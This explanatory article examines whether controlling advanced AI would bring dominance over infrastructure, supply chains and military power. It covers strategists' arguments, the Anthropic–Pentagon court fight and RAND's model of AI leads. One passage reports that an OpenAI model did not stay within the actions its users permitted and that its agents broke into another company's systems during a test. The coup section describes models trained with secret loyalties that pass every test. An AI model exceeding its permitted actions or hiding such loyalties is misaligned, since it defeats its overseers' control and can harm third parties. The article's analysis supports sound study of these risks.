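# Whether control of transformative AI would bring dominance over infrastructure, supply chains and military power

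## The claim that control of AI brings dominance

Many strategists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that whoever controls the most advanced AI will gain power over everyone else, including over infrastructure, supply chains and the outcome of wars. Some add that no rival could resist. Others answer that capable AI does not by itself confer power, because turning it into wealth, weapons or influence can be slow and expensive, and can fail. States, companies or small groups within either could hold such power, although most of the literature is about the United States and China.

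### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, so a system could qualify without being good at everything. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability, but definitions differ. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert views on AI's consequences, sets a stricter standard: systems that could automate most of the tasks people perform. *Superintelligence* is AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, though some writers reserve the word for a system that would outdo all of humanity combined.

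A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run such a model. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, the *model weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough chips, including a thief who has copied the weights, can run the model without repeating the training. *Critical infrastructure* consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, communications, transport, finance and health care.

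### What the proponents hold

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term *decisive strategic advantage*, which means superiority in technology and other resources great enough for complete world domination. An actor with this advantage might then set up what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A country that outproduces its nearest rival five to one, and would win most battles against it, still lacks a decisive strategic advantage if the rival can refuse its demands and survive.

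Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, applied the idea to relations between states. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He argued that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, and could set them to work on weapons. A century of military progress might then take less than a decade. Once the same systems had solved robotics, automated factories would build millions of interceptors and billions of drones.

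Aschenbrenner illustrates the claim with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while the Iraqis lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. Military technology would then have to advance seven to thirty times as fast as it normally does, and reach the troops at that speed. The coalition's edge in 1991 came from munitions, sights and aircraft that were already built and that crews already knew how to use. A laboratory with a three-year lead would start with none of these. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or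 how much friction would slow progress, but he replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances.

He also describes a faster version, in which a lead of a few months is decisive. It depends on an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that AI goes from roughly human-level to far above it within a few months. The first superintelligences might then shut down an opponent's forces by hacking alone, before anyone had built a robot factory. This version largely avoids the problem of production, but it relies heavily on cyberattack and on the opponent's forces depending on systems that an attacker can reach.

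Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has based a strategy for democracies on this claim. He first outlined it in a 2024 essay, which Max Tegmark quotes in a rebuttal, *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" while sharing the technology's benefits with countries that join (the carrot). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argued that if one country's military owned what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and no other country had anything equivalent, the others could hardly defend themselves. He compared the contest to a war between humans and mice. He argues that democracies have to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily and should refuse to sell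 China chips or the tools to make them.

Later the same year, Amodei put figures on the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A state with a virtual population of 100 million geniuses could assign ten million each to tasks such as military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. In his view, AI would then probably be "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation." A country three years behind the leader might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

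That comparison claims far more than Aschenbrenner's does. Both men have a lag of about three years in mind, but Aschenbrenner equates it with a few decades of military technology and Amodei with several centuries. Neither derives his figure, and both use it only to illustrate a large gap. It remains an open question how large a gap a given lead would produce. Amodei also has a commercial stake. Amadori and colleagues cite an Anthropic pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch, in which the company said that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This stake does not refute Amodei's view, and he himself lists AI companies among the actors who might abuse such power, but it is a reason to ask for the intermediate steps in his argument.

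### The answer from CNAS

The most direct reply of 2026 comes from CNAS. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is about to, and argues that success in building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either the United States or China. The state that had AGI would still have to apply it to specific tasks that are worth doing, and the system would have to do them at a lower cost than the alternatives. If an ordinary missile can disable a substation more cheaply than an AI-designed cyber operation can, the AI adds little to the attacker's power. Stokes writes that sometimes the conversion might not work at all.

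He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- consolidated influence over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends their makers did not intend;
- downstream political effects.

The list covers losses of power as well as gains. A state that loses control of its own AI systems has become weaker by building them. Political effects can also work against the leading state, and the report recommends that Washington prepare programmes to cushion the shock of AGI so that society holds together.

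Older work on technology and national power gives some support to the emphasis on conversion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET 2021) gives the example of Blitzkrieg, in which motor vehicles and radios mattered because the German army worked out a new way of using them. The industrial revolution had a wider effect, since it made access to certain resources, and the industry to exploit them, central to national power, but changes that broad took longer to appear. An AI that can design the new organisation might shorten the delay, but institutions would still have to adopt its advice.

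The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence and CNAS about AGI, and one can consistently believe that human-level AI would bring dominance slowly and that far more capable AI would bring it fast. The practical disagreement is then about how soon superintelligence would follow AGI. CNAS also denies only that dominance is automatic. It recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The exercise would make little sense if possessing AGI were unimportant, and there would be little point in preparing to steal it if the country behind could never catch up. CNAS calls its own method "informed speculation," which describes the proponents' essays equally well.

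### Capability, advantage, leverage and dominance

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing capability, advantage, leverage and dominance. A *capability* is the ability to do something. For example, a state whose AI finds a flaw in the software that runs a rival's power grid can use the flaw to cut the power. An *advantage* is the ability to do it better than the rival, as when the attacker's AI finds flaws faster than the defender's engineers can repair them. *Leverage* is the ability to change what others do by harming them or withholding benefits from them. A country that makes an industrial part nobody else can make holds what strategists call a chokepoint, which gives it leverage over every buyer. *Dominance* means getting one's way in a domain while others cannot effectively resist, as the coalition did in the air over Iraq in 1991.

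A state that could black out a rival's cities at will might still be unable to make the rival obey. The rival may repair the grid, run parts of it by hand, ration power, retaliate, or accept the damage because giving in would be worse. A threat brings obedience only if the victim expects the harm to outweigh the concession and to stop if it concedes. An attacker's skill with software doesn't guarantee either condition.

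Dominance in one domain does not automatically spread to others either. In 1991, the coalition that controlled Iraq's skies and broke its army in the field achieved its goal of freeing Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power for another twelve years, until the United States and its allies invaded with ground troops. Anyone who claims that AI brings "dominance" therefore needs to specify what it brings dominance over. A decisive strategic advantage is the special case of dominance over everything that matters.

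### Four steps, and how they combine

Laid out in full, the argument for dominance has four steps.

1. **Control.** An actor controls an advanced AI: the system does what the actor wants, and nobody else can seize it or switch it off.
2. **Lead.** The actor's rivals lack an equivalent for long enough to matter.
3. **Conversion.** The actor turns the AI into means it can use, such as weapons in service, factories in production or access to a rival's networks.
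4. **Resistance.** The rivals can neither offset those means nor stop the actor before it uses them.

If any one of these conditions fails, so does the conclusion. Without control, the power belongs to someone else or to the AI. If rivals have an equivalent system, they can use it to respond in kind. An actor that can't turn the AI's designs into physical capabilities has only the designs, and one whose rivals can still resist has an expensive new arsenal but not dominance.

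In their survey, Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, which differ over which of the argument's four steps they accept. Adherents of the *dominance doctrine* accept all four. They support the second by arguing that when AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, so the leader improves faster than the follower and even a small gap widens. They expect the leader then to acquire new weapons and defences, potentially including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and to be able to shut down every other AI programme by threats or force. Adherents of the *extinction doctrine* agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they reject the first step because they expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and probably go extinct as a result. Tegmark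 objects to Amodei's programme on this ground, arguing that the only winners of a race between the United States and China will be machines. Adherents of the *replacement doctrine* reject the third and fourth steps. They expect AI to take over a large share of human work without overturning the existing order, and in particular without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

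These categories come from published statements, so they show the main positions in the debate but give little indication of how many experts hold each one. The boundaries between them are also not sharp, and many of the people the survey covers hedge between doctrines.

Someone can find each of the four steps likely and still be wrong to accept the conclusion. If each step has a 70% probability and the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The 70% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

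The steps are not independent, however. A longer lead makes conversion more likely to succeed: if a drone factory takes two years to build, a lead of six months is too short and a lead of three years is ample. A longer lead also makes resistance harder. Amodei considers the objection that rivals could counter drones with drones and cyberattack with cyberdefence, and answers that such defences will work only with comparably powerful AI behind them. If he is right, the fourth step depends mostly on the second. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious exception because it needs no AI, though Amodei doubts, without being sure, that it would hold. A lead may help with control too. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could slow down to make its systems safe, whereas one with a two-month lead would have no margin to do so.

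The correct calculation therefore multiplies the probability of control by the probability of a lead given control, then by the probability of conversion given both, and so on. For example, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be explosive or gradual, and each step has a 90% chance in the explosive case and a 50% chance in the gradual case. Each step still has a 70% chance on average, as before. But the chance that all four hold is 66% in the explosive case and 6% in the gradual case, which averages to 36%, half as much again as the 24% obtained by treating the steps as independent.

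Dependence between the steps can also lower the joint probability. A long and visible lead gives rivals time and motive to strike first, and Aschenbrenner, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, worries about last-ditch sabotage by a China that sees itself losing. An actor that hurries to secure its lead may also take less care to keep its AI under control. With four steps at 70% each, the joint probability can be anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how the steps are related. The 24% figure is therefore useful as a warning against carelessly multiplying plausible claims, but it is a poor estimate of the chance of dominance. Most of the uncertainty is about the size and length of the lead, because so many of the other factors depend on it.

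### What follows from fewer steps

Many conclusions weaker than world domination don't require the full argument. To cause serious damage, an actor needs to control a capable system and turn its capabilities into real-world effects in one narrow area, which a small group might manage with no lead over any state. An actor has leverage only if its target lacks a quick substitute or defence, which can be true in one industry for a few years while the overall balance of power hardly changes. An economic lead can also last without making anyone's military helpless. RAND, the American research organisation, uses *decisive economic advantage* to mean a self-reinforcing early lead in AGI, as distinct from a temporary head start.

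Power can shift even when several powers are equally matched in AI. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between ideological, economic, military and political power. Each kind can be exchanged for the others. A businessman who funds a politician, for example, turns economic power into political power. If AI does the work that people used to do, income and bargaining strength pass from workers to the owners of capital. A decisive lead in AI would amplify this shift, but the shift would also occur without one.

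The same applies to domestic rule. Amodei points out that if several states had powerful AI and none could overpower the others, each could still use it to repress its own population, because citizens would have no comparable system to defend themselves with. A government in that position needs a lead over its own citizens but not over foreign rivals.

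## What controlling an advanced AI consists of and who has it

The argument that control of advanced AI would bring dominance starts with an actor who has that control. In practice, several parties each hold part of it, and one of them can often block the others. A laboratory may own a model that it cannot run without someone else's chips. A government may be able to ban a model but not to make the developer build the version it wants.

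### The layers of control

| Layer | Who holds it in late 2026 | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The laboratory that trained the model, and any customer that runs its own copy | A thief who copies them, or a government that orders the laboratory to hand them over |
| Owning or hosting the compute | Cloud companies and data-centre owners, sometimes the laboratory's own competitors | The owner, by ending the lease; a government, by restricting chips or power |
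| Deciding who gets access | The laboratory, until it delivers a copy to someone else | A government that forbids sales or compels them |
| Setting what the model will and will not do | The laboratory, through training and terms of use | Anyone who has the weights and retrains the model; a customer big enough to dictate terms |
| Legal authority over the company | The government of the country where it operates | Courts and legislatures |
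| Having the model follow instructions | Nobody, with full reliability | An attacker who manipulates the model, or a flaw in its training |

Some developers publish their models' weights and so give up most of these layers of control, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Compute is the layer a leading laboratory is least likely to own outright. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, the former xAI, whose Grok chatbot competes with Anthropic's model, Claude. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, the agreements run through 2029 and could cost up to $120.5 billion. After early 2027 either party can cancel on 90 days' notice, so a competitor could withdraw the chips. SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by doing so. It attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to a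 single unnamed customer, which a Bloomberg source identified as Anthropic. Anthropic also has other suppliers. The maximum cost of the SpaceX agreements is about 13% of the $900.9 billion in commitments Anthropic disclosed, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure.

A buyer that hosts the software on its own machines has only partial control over it. In November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for the Maven Smart System, a battlefield analysis platform made by the American company Palantir. The Polish defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* objects that this does not settle who writes and updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave after three years. After a dispute with the supplier,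 a buyer's copy might keep working, but it would fall behind the versions sold to others.

Control of Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies, is divided in a similar way. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Department of Defense or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or read what users type. The copy does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic's usage policy for the department is purely a contract term. The company has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the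 department uses the model.

Anthropic does control how its models are trained. If it has trained a model to refuse certain requests, the model keeps those refusals on any server, and a customer who wanted to remove them would need the weights and the skill to retrain it. This became the central issue in the court case.

### Anthropic against the Department of Defense

Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, got on well until autumn 2025. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Then the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions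 but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later said that the two threats contradict each other, since one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is essential.

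Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March. The department was still negotiating a day after signing it, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed the company that "we are very close here."

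Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems where an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

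Anthropic won under the narrower law on 27 August, when Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. She struck down the section 3252 designation and permanently blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the department free to choose another supplier. Anthropic lost under the broader law on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

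The two courts drew different conclusions from much the same facts about who controls a delivered model. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government abandoned that claim once it was clear that the company had no access. The appeals court's majority said training was enough, because the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company never accessed the model again. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

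The evidence for that prospect is thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists two items: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. Lin gives a milder account of what seem to be the same episodes. In that account, the refusals came from the ordinary commercial model, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in place of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had commented on the operation to a software vendor, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. But the appeals court had to decide only whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable, not whether Claude would probably fail. It also resolved ambiguities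 in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

The legal fight was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the litigation database Clearinghouse (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely"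 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader limits than the two restrictions Lin describes.

### Whether the company or the state was in control

The department wanted to use Claude without limits, while Anthropic wanted to keep the department as a customer and maintain two limits. Neither got what it wanted, because Anthropic lost the department as a customer and the department was left without Claude.

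After the company's refusal, the military kept using the copies of Claude it already had. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after its own deadline. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter said Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. The department ran the model for seven months after publicly calling its maker a threat, partly because engineers had built Claude deep into Maven. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools "are not just plug and play."

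The state could shut Anthropic out of military work and make other customers nervous. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet the company raised about $81 billion when it went public in November. Lin's orders had kept the widest measures suspended since March, so the effect of the complete ban is unknown, and the share sale doesn't prove that a laboratory can easily withstand a hostile government.

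The availability of other suppliers decided much of the outcome. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, and the department signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. By September it was moving its classified work to other suppliers, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). If Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else, excluding it would have hurt the department more than the company, and the government would have had to accept Anthropic's terms or compel it to cooperate. Events in the spring hinted at this. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, officials discussed working with the company on it while the government was trying to remove another Anthropic model. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency was deploying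 Mythos.

It is harder to say whether compulsion would have worked. The Defense Production Act might secure copies of an existing model, but making reluctant engineers train a different one well would be more difficult. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide whether it reaches that far. In the American case, then, the company controls what gets built, and whoever runs a delivered copy controls its use. The state can exclude or punish the company but has not shown that it can command it. Because control is divided in this way, the power of the country's best AI can't simply be attributed to "the United States."

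Supporters of the government think the state should have more control than that. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the department in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor who can withhold or set conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a serious point about accountability, but it is unclear how far the principle extends. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send its employees into a war zone without protection.

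### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court's decision, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

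The signatories have since agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and would have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

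If the companies keep these promises, outsiders will learn more about how well each one supervises its systems. But the accord transfers no layer of control to the government. The companies hire the auditors, their boards judge whether they have complied, and a company that withdrew would break no law. The accord's practical force comes from the government's other powers, including the contracts it awards and the designation it had just defended in court. Anthropic, for example, signed while the administration was still calling it a security risk.

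### How a small group could turn control into power at home

The people inside a government or laboratory do not have equal control over its AI, and some of them might use it against the rest. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI would remove an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for other people's cooperation. A would-be ruler needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out orders and technicians who will keep things running. In August 1991, the Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev gave up within three days, in part because commanders and special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would refuse orders only if someone had trained them to.

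Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes. With *singular loyalties*, a head of state or commander openly replaces personnel with AI systems that answer only to that person. This requires only the authority to decide whose orders the systems obey. With *secret loyalties*, someone at a developer trains a model to secretly serve a particular person or group while behaving normally in every test. The armed forces then install it themselves. Such a model could pass its loyalty on to later models it helps build. It would not have to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside. With *exclusive access*, a few senior people keep the most capable system to themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain enough power to seize the rest.

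Each route depends on a different layer of control. Singular loyalties depend on legal authority, secret loyalties on training, and the last route on access, so a defence against one may do nothing about another. The concern in Michael's memo about "hidden biases or backdoors", for instance, is about secret loyalties. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would plant any, and nothing in the record to explain why the department's own testing would miss them. Those findings were a sound answer to the accusation against Anthropic, but they don't settle the general concern, because in the secret-loyalty scenario the model is built to pass the tests.

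The usual reply is that institutions, beginning with the courts, would stand in the way. The Anthropic case partly supports this, since a single judge suspended a presidential order within weeks and the agencies complied for more than five months. But in April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, citing the dangers of judicial interference "during an active military conflict", and a leader planning a coup might well be able to cite one too. Court orders also work only if officials carry them out, and those officials are among the people singularly loyal AI would replace.

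Rival agencies and suppliers are another check. A secret loyalty in one company's model is less dangerous if the army, the police and the intelligence services buy from different companies, which is why Davidson and his co-authors recommend this. They also want laboratories to share their most capable systems with several independent bodies, so that no small group has sole use of them. But having different suppliers does little to protect against a commander-in-chief, who can give the same instruction to every system the state owns.

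The plotters would also depend on physical infrastructure. Anthropic has said that Colossus 1, one of the data centres it rents from SpaceX, provides more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity through over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Someone has to maintain the machines and keep the electricity on, and a grid operator who opposed the plotters could cut the power. This dependence is a strong reason to doubt that a coup from inside a laboratory would succeed, because a laboratory has no troops to guard its buildings. The objection is weaker when a model already runs on the military's own servers, and weaker still if the plotters need the site for only a few days.

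The greatest obstacle for now is probably that soldiers are still human. Software can take over the work of analysts, censors and clerks long before machines can hold a capital city. As long as people carry the weapons, some of them can refuse orders. Replacing them would take years and be hard to hide. Kahn's remark about Maven applies here too. If it took the Pentagon seven months to remove one model, nobody will replace an army unnoticed. A government that only wanted to watch and punish its opponents would face a much smaller obstacle.

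Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup. The FASCSA ruling complicates this. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the decision could turn the statute into a tool against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. On paper, refusing to help with an illegal seizure of power is compatible with a contract for "all lawful uses". But in a real crisis the person giving the orders would insist that they were lawful, and the developer of a model trained to doubt him would look much like the unreliable supplier the court had in mind.

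### When nobody is in control

OpenAI had trained GPT-6.1 Astra, held its weights and could decide who would use it. It planned to release the model publicly in October 2026. In September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably keep to the systems and actions that its users had permitted. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems during a test in July.

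An AI that strays only occasionally can still be a poor instrument of power, because large operations consist of many actions. If an AI stays within its instructions 99.9% of the time and its lapses are independent, the chance that it never strays is about 37% over 1,000 actions (0.999^1000) and less than one in 20,000 over 10,000 actions. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a breach, the operator would need a system that strays less than once in about 9,500 actions. These figures are only illustrative, since OpenAI's failure rate is not public, but they show why a model that looks dependable in a short trial can be unfit for a campaign.

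People could restore control by checking each action before the system takes it, but they would lose the speed and scale that made the AI valuable. Amodei's picture of a state that assigns ten million AI geniuses to each task assumes that nobody has to check each AI's actions.

Coercion becomes harder too, because an operator who isn't sure of being able to call off an attack cannot credibly promise to end it once the victim concedes. An AI that spread from an enemy's network into a neutral country's might also bring that country into the war as a new opponent. These risks would give even a government with no scruples about using such a system reason to hesitate.

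Changing suppliers does not remove the problem of unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." They were talking about Claude, but the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other model of its kind. The Pentagon's new contracts settled the dispute over terms of use but did not make the models more predictable.

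How much control the holder of an advanced AI needs depends on what the holder wants to do with it. Governing a country, running an army or extracting concessions from a rival requires results that the holder can predict and stop. Causing destruction requires much less control, and an actor who does not care who or what is harmed could use a system that OpenAI would not release.

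## How long a lead in AI lasts

An actor that controls an advanced AI has an edge over its rivals only while they lack an equivalent. Economists use the term *first-mover advantage* for whatever an actor gains by having a capability before others, whether or not the gain lasts. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both illustrate their claims with leads of up to three years. Whether anyone could hold a lead that long depends on how fast rivals copy the leader and whether the leader can use its AI to pull further ahead.

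### Why a lead might shrink or grow

Leads in technology usually shrink because followers don't have to repeat the leader's work. They read published research, hire people who took part in it, and learn from the finished product which approach worked. In AI, followers can also steal a model's weights or use *distillation*, in which a developer puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the best answers. Both methods give the follower what the leader has already built, so a leader that keeps improving can stay ahead.

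Those who expect leads to grow rely mainly on the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research. A lead could also grow more slowly if the country with better AI uses it more widely, learns from that use, earns more, and spends some of the extra income on more chips.

Both stories are plausible, and without numbers there is no way to choose between them.

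### RAND's model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) combines the two accounts in a single model, built for RAND. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so zero means parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a threefold lead becomes ninefold.

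Each gap changes every year by the sum of several terms:

- technology gap: φ + λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- deployment gap: ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap
- hardware gap: ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The first term on each line is the leader's head start, which fades after a set period. The three lambdas describe how each gap's current size affects its growth. A negative lambda means the gap shrinks through imitation and catch-up; at −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. A positive λx means better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster, as in an intelligence explosion. β is the strength of learning from use, ρ is the extent to which better technology encourages wider use, and μ is the extent to which extra income pays for extra hardware.

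Hardware also limits deployment. When the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the leader cannot run all the AI it would like to, and a braking term in the model slows deployment. The leader then learns only from the AI it runs.

Once the head start is over, the question is whether the gaps feed each other faster than they leak. Suppose that hardware is ample, λx is negative, and the technology gap is 1. Better technology pushes the deployment gap up by ρ a year while the gap leaks at the rate λz, so the deployment gap settles at ρ divided by the size of λz. That much extra use adds β times as much to the technology gap each year, and imitation removes an amount equal to the size of λx. The lead therefore grows if

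β × ρ > λx × λz.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. Better technology raises the leader's income, part of the income buys hardware, and the hardware allows more use and more learning. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

Sytsma calls the loop with ample hardware the *development flywheel*. Neither condition requires AI that improves itself. A leader whose technology leaks steadily to its rival can still extend its lead if use, learning and investment reinforce each other strongly enough. Slow capital markets delay the growth in the income gap but don't stop it.

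To show how the conditions work, he set out several archetypes, which are invented cases and not estimates. Putting his values into the two conditions gives these results:

| Archetype | λx | Ample hardware: β × ρ against λx × λz | Scarce hardware: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) | Outcome over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Return towards parity |
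| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | A lasting but limited lead |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Runaway lead |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | Runaway lead |

In the scaling-wall case, AI progress stalls, learning from use is weak, and the follower catches up. In the flywheel case, technology leaks almost as fast, but learning from use is so strong that the lead grows faster and faster. By the same arithmetic, the gap would double in about a year with ample hardware, or about four and a half years if hardware were scarce.

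Whether the stable gap grows or shrinks depends on how much hardware the leader can get. With all the hardware it wanted, a leader with a technology gap of 1 would have a deployment gap of about 2.7. Learning would then add 0.53 a year to the technology gap while imitation removed 0.15, so the lead would keep growing. When hardware is scarce, the same technology gap supports a hardware gap of only 0.5. Learning then adds just 0.10 a year while imitation still removes 0.15, so the lead shrinks, with a half-life of about 30 years. Over any period that matters to a government, such a lead would look permanent, even though learning adds too little to sustain it.

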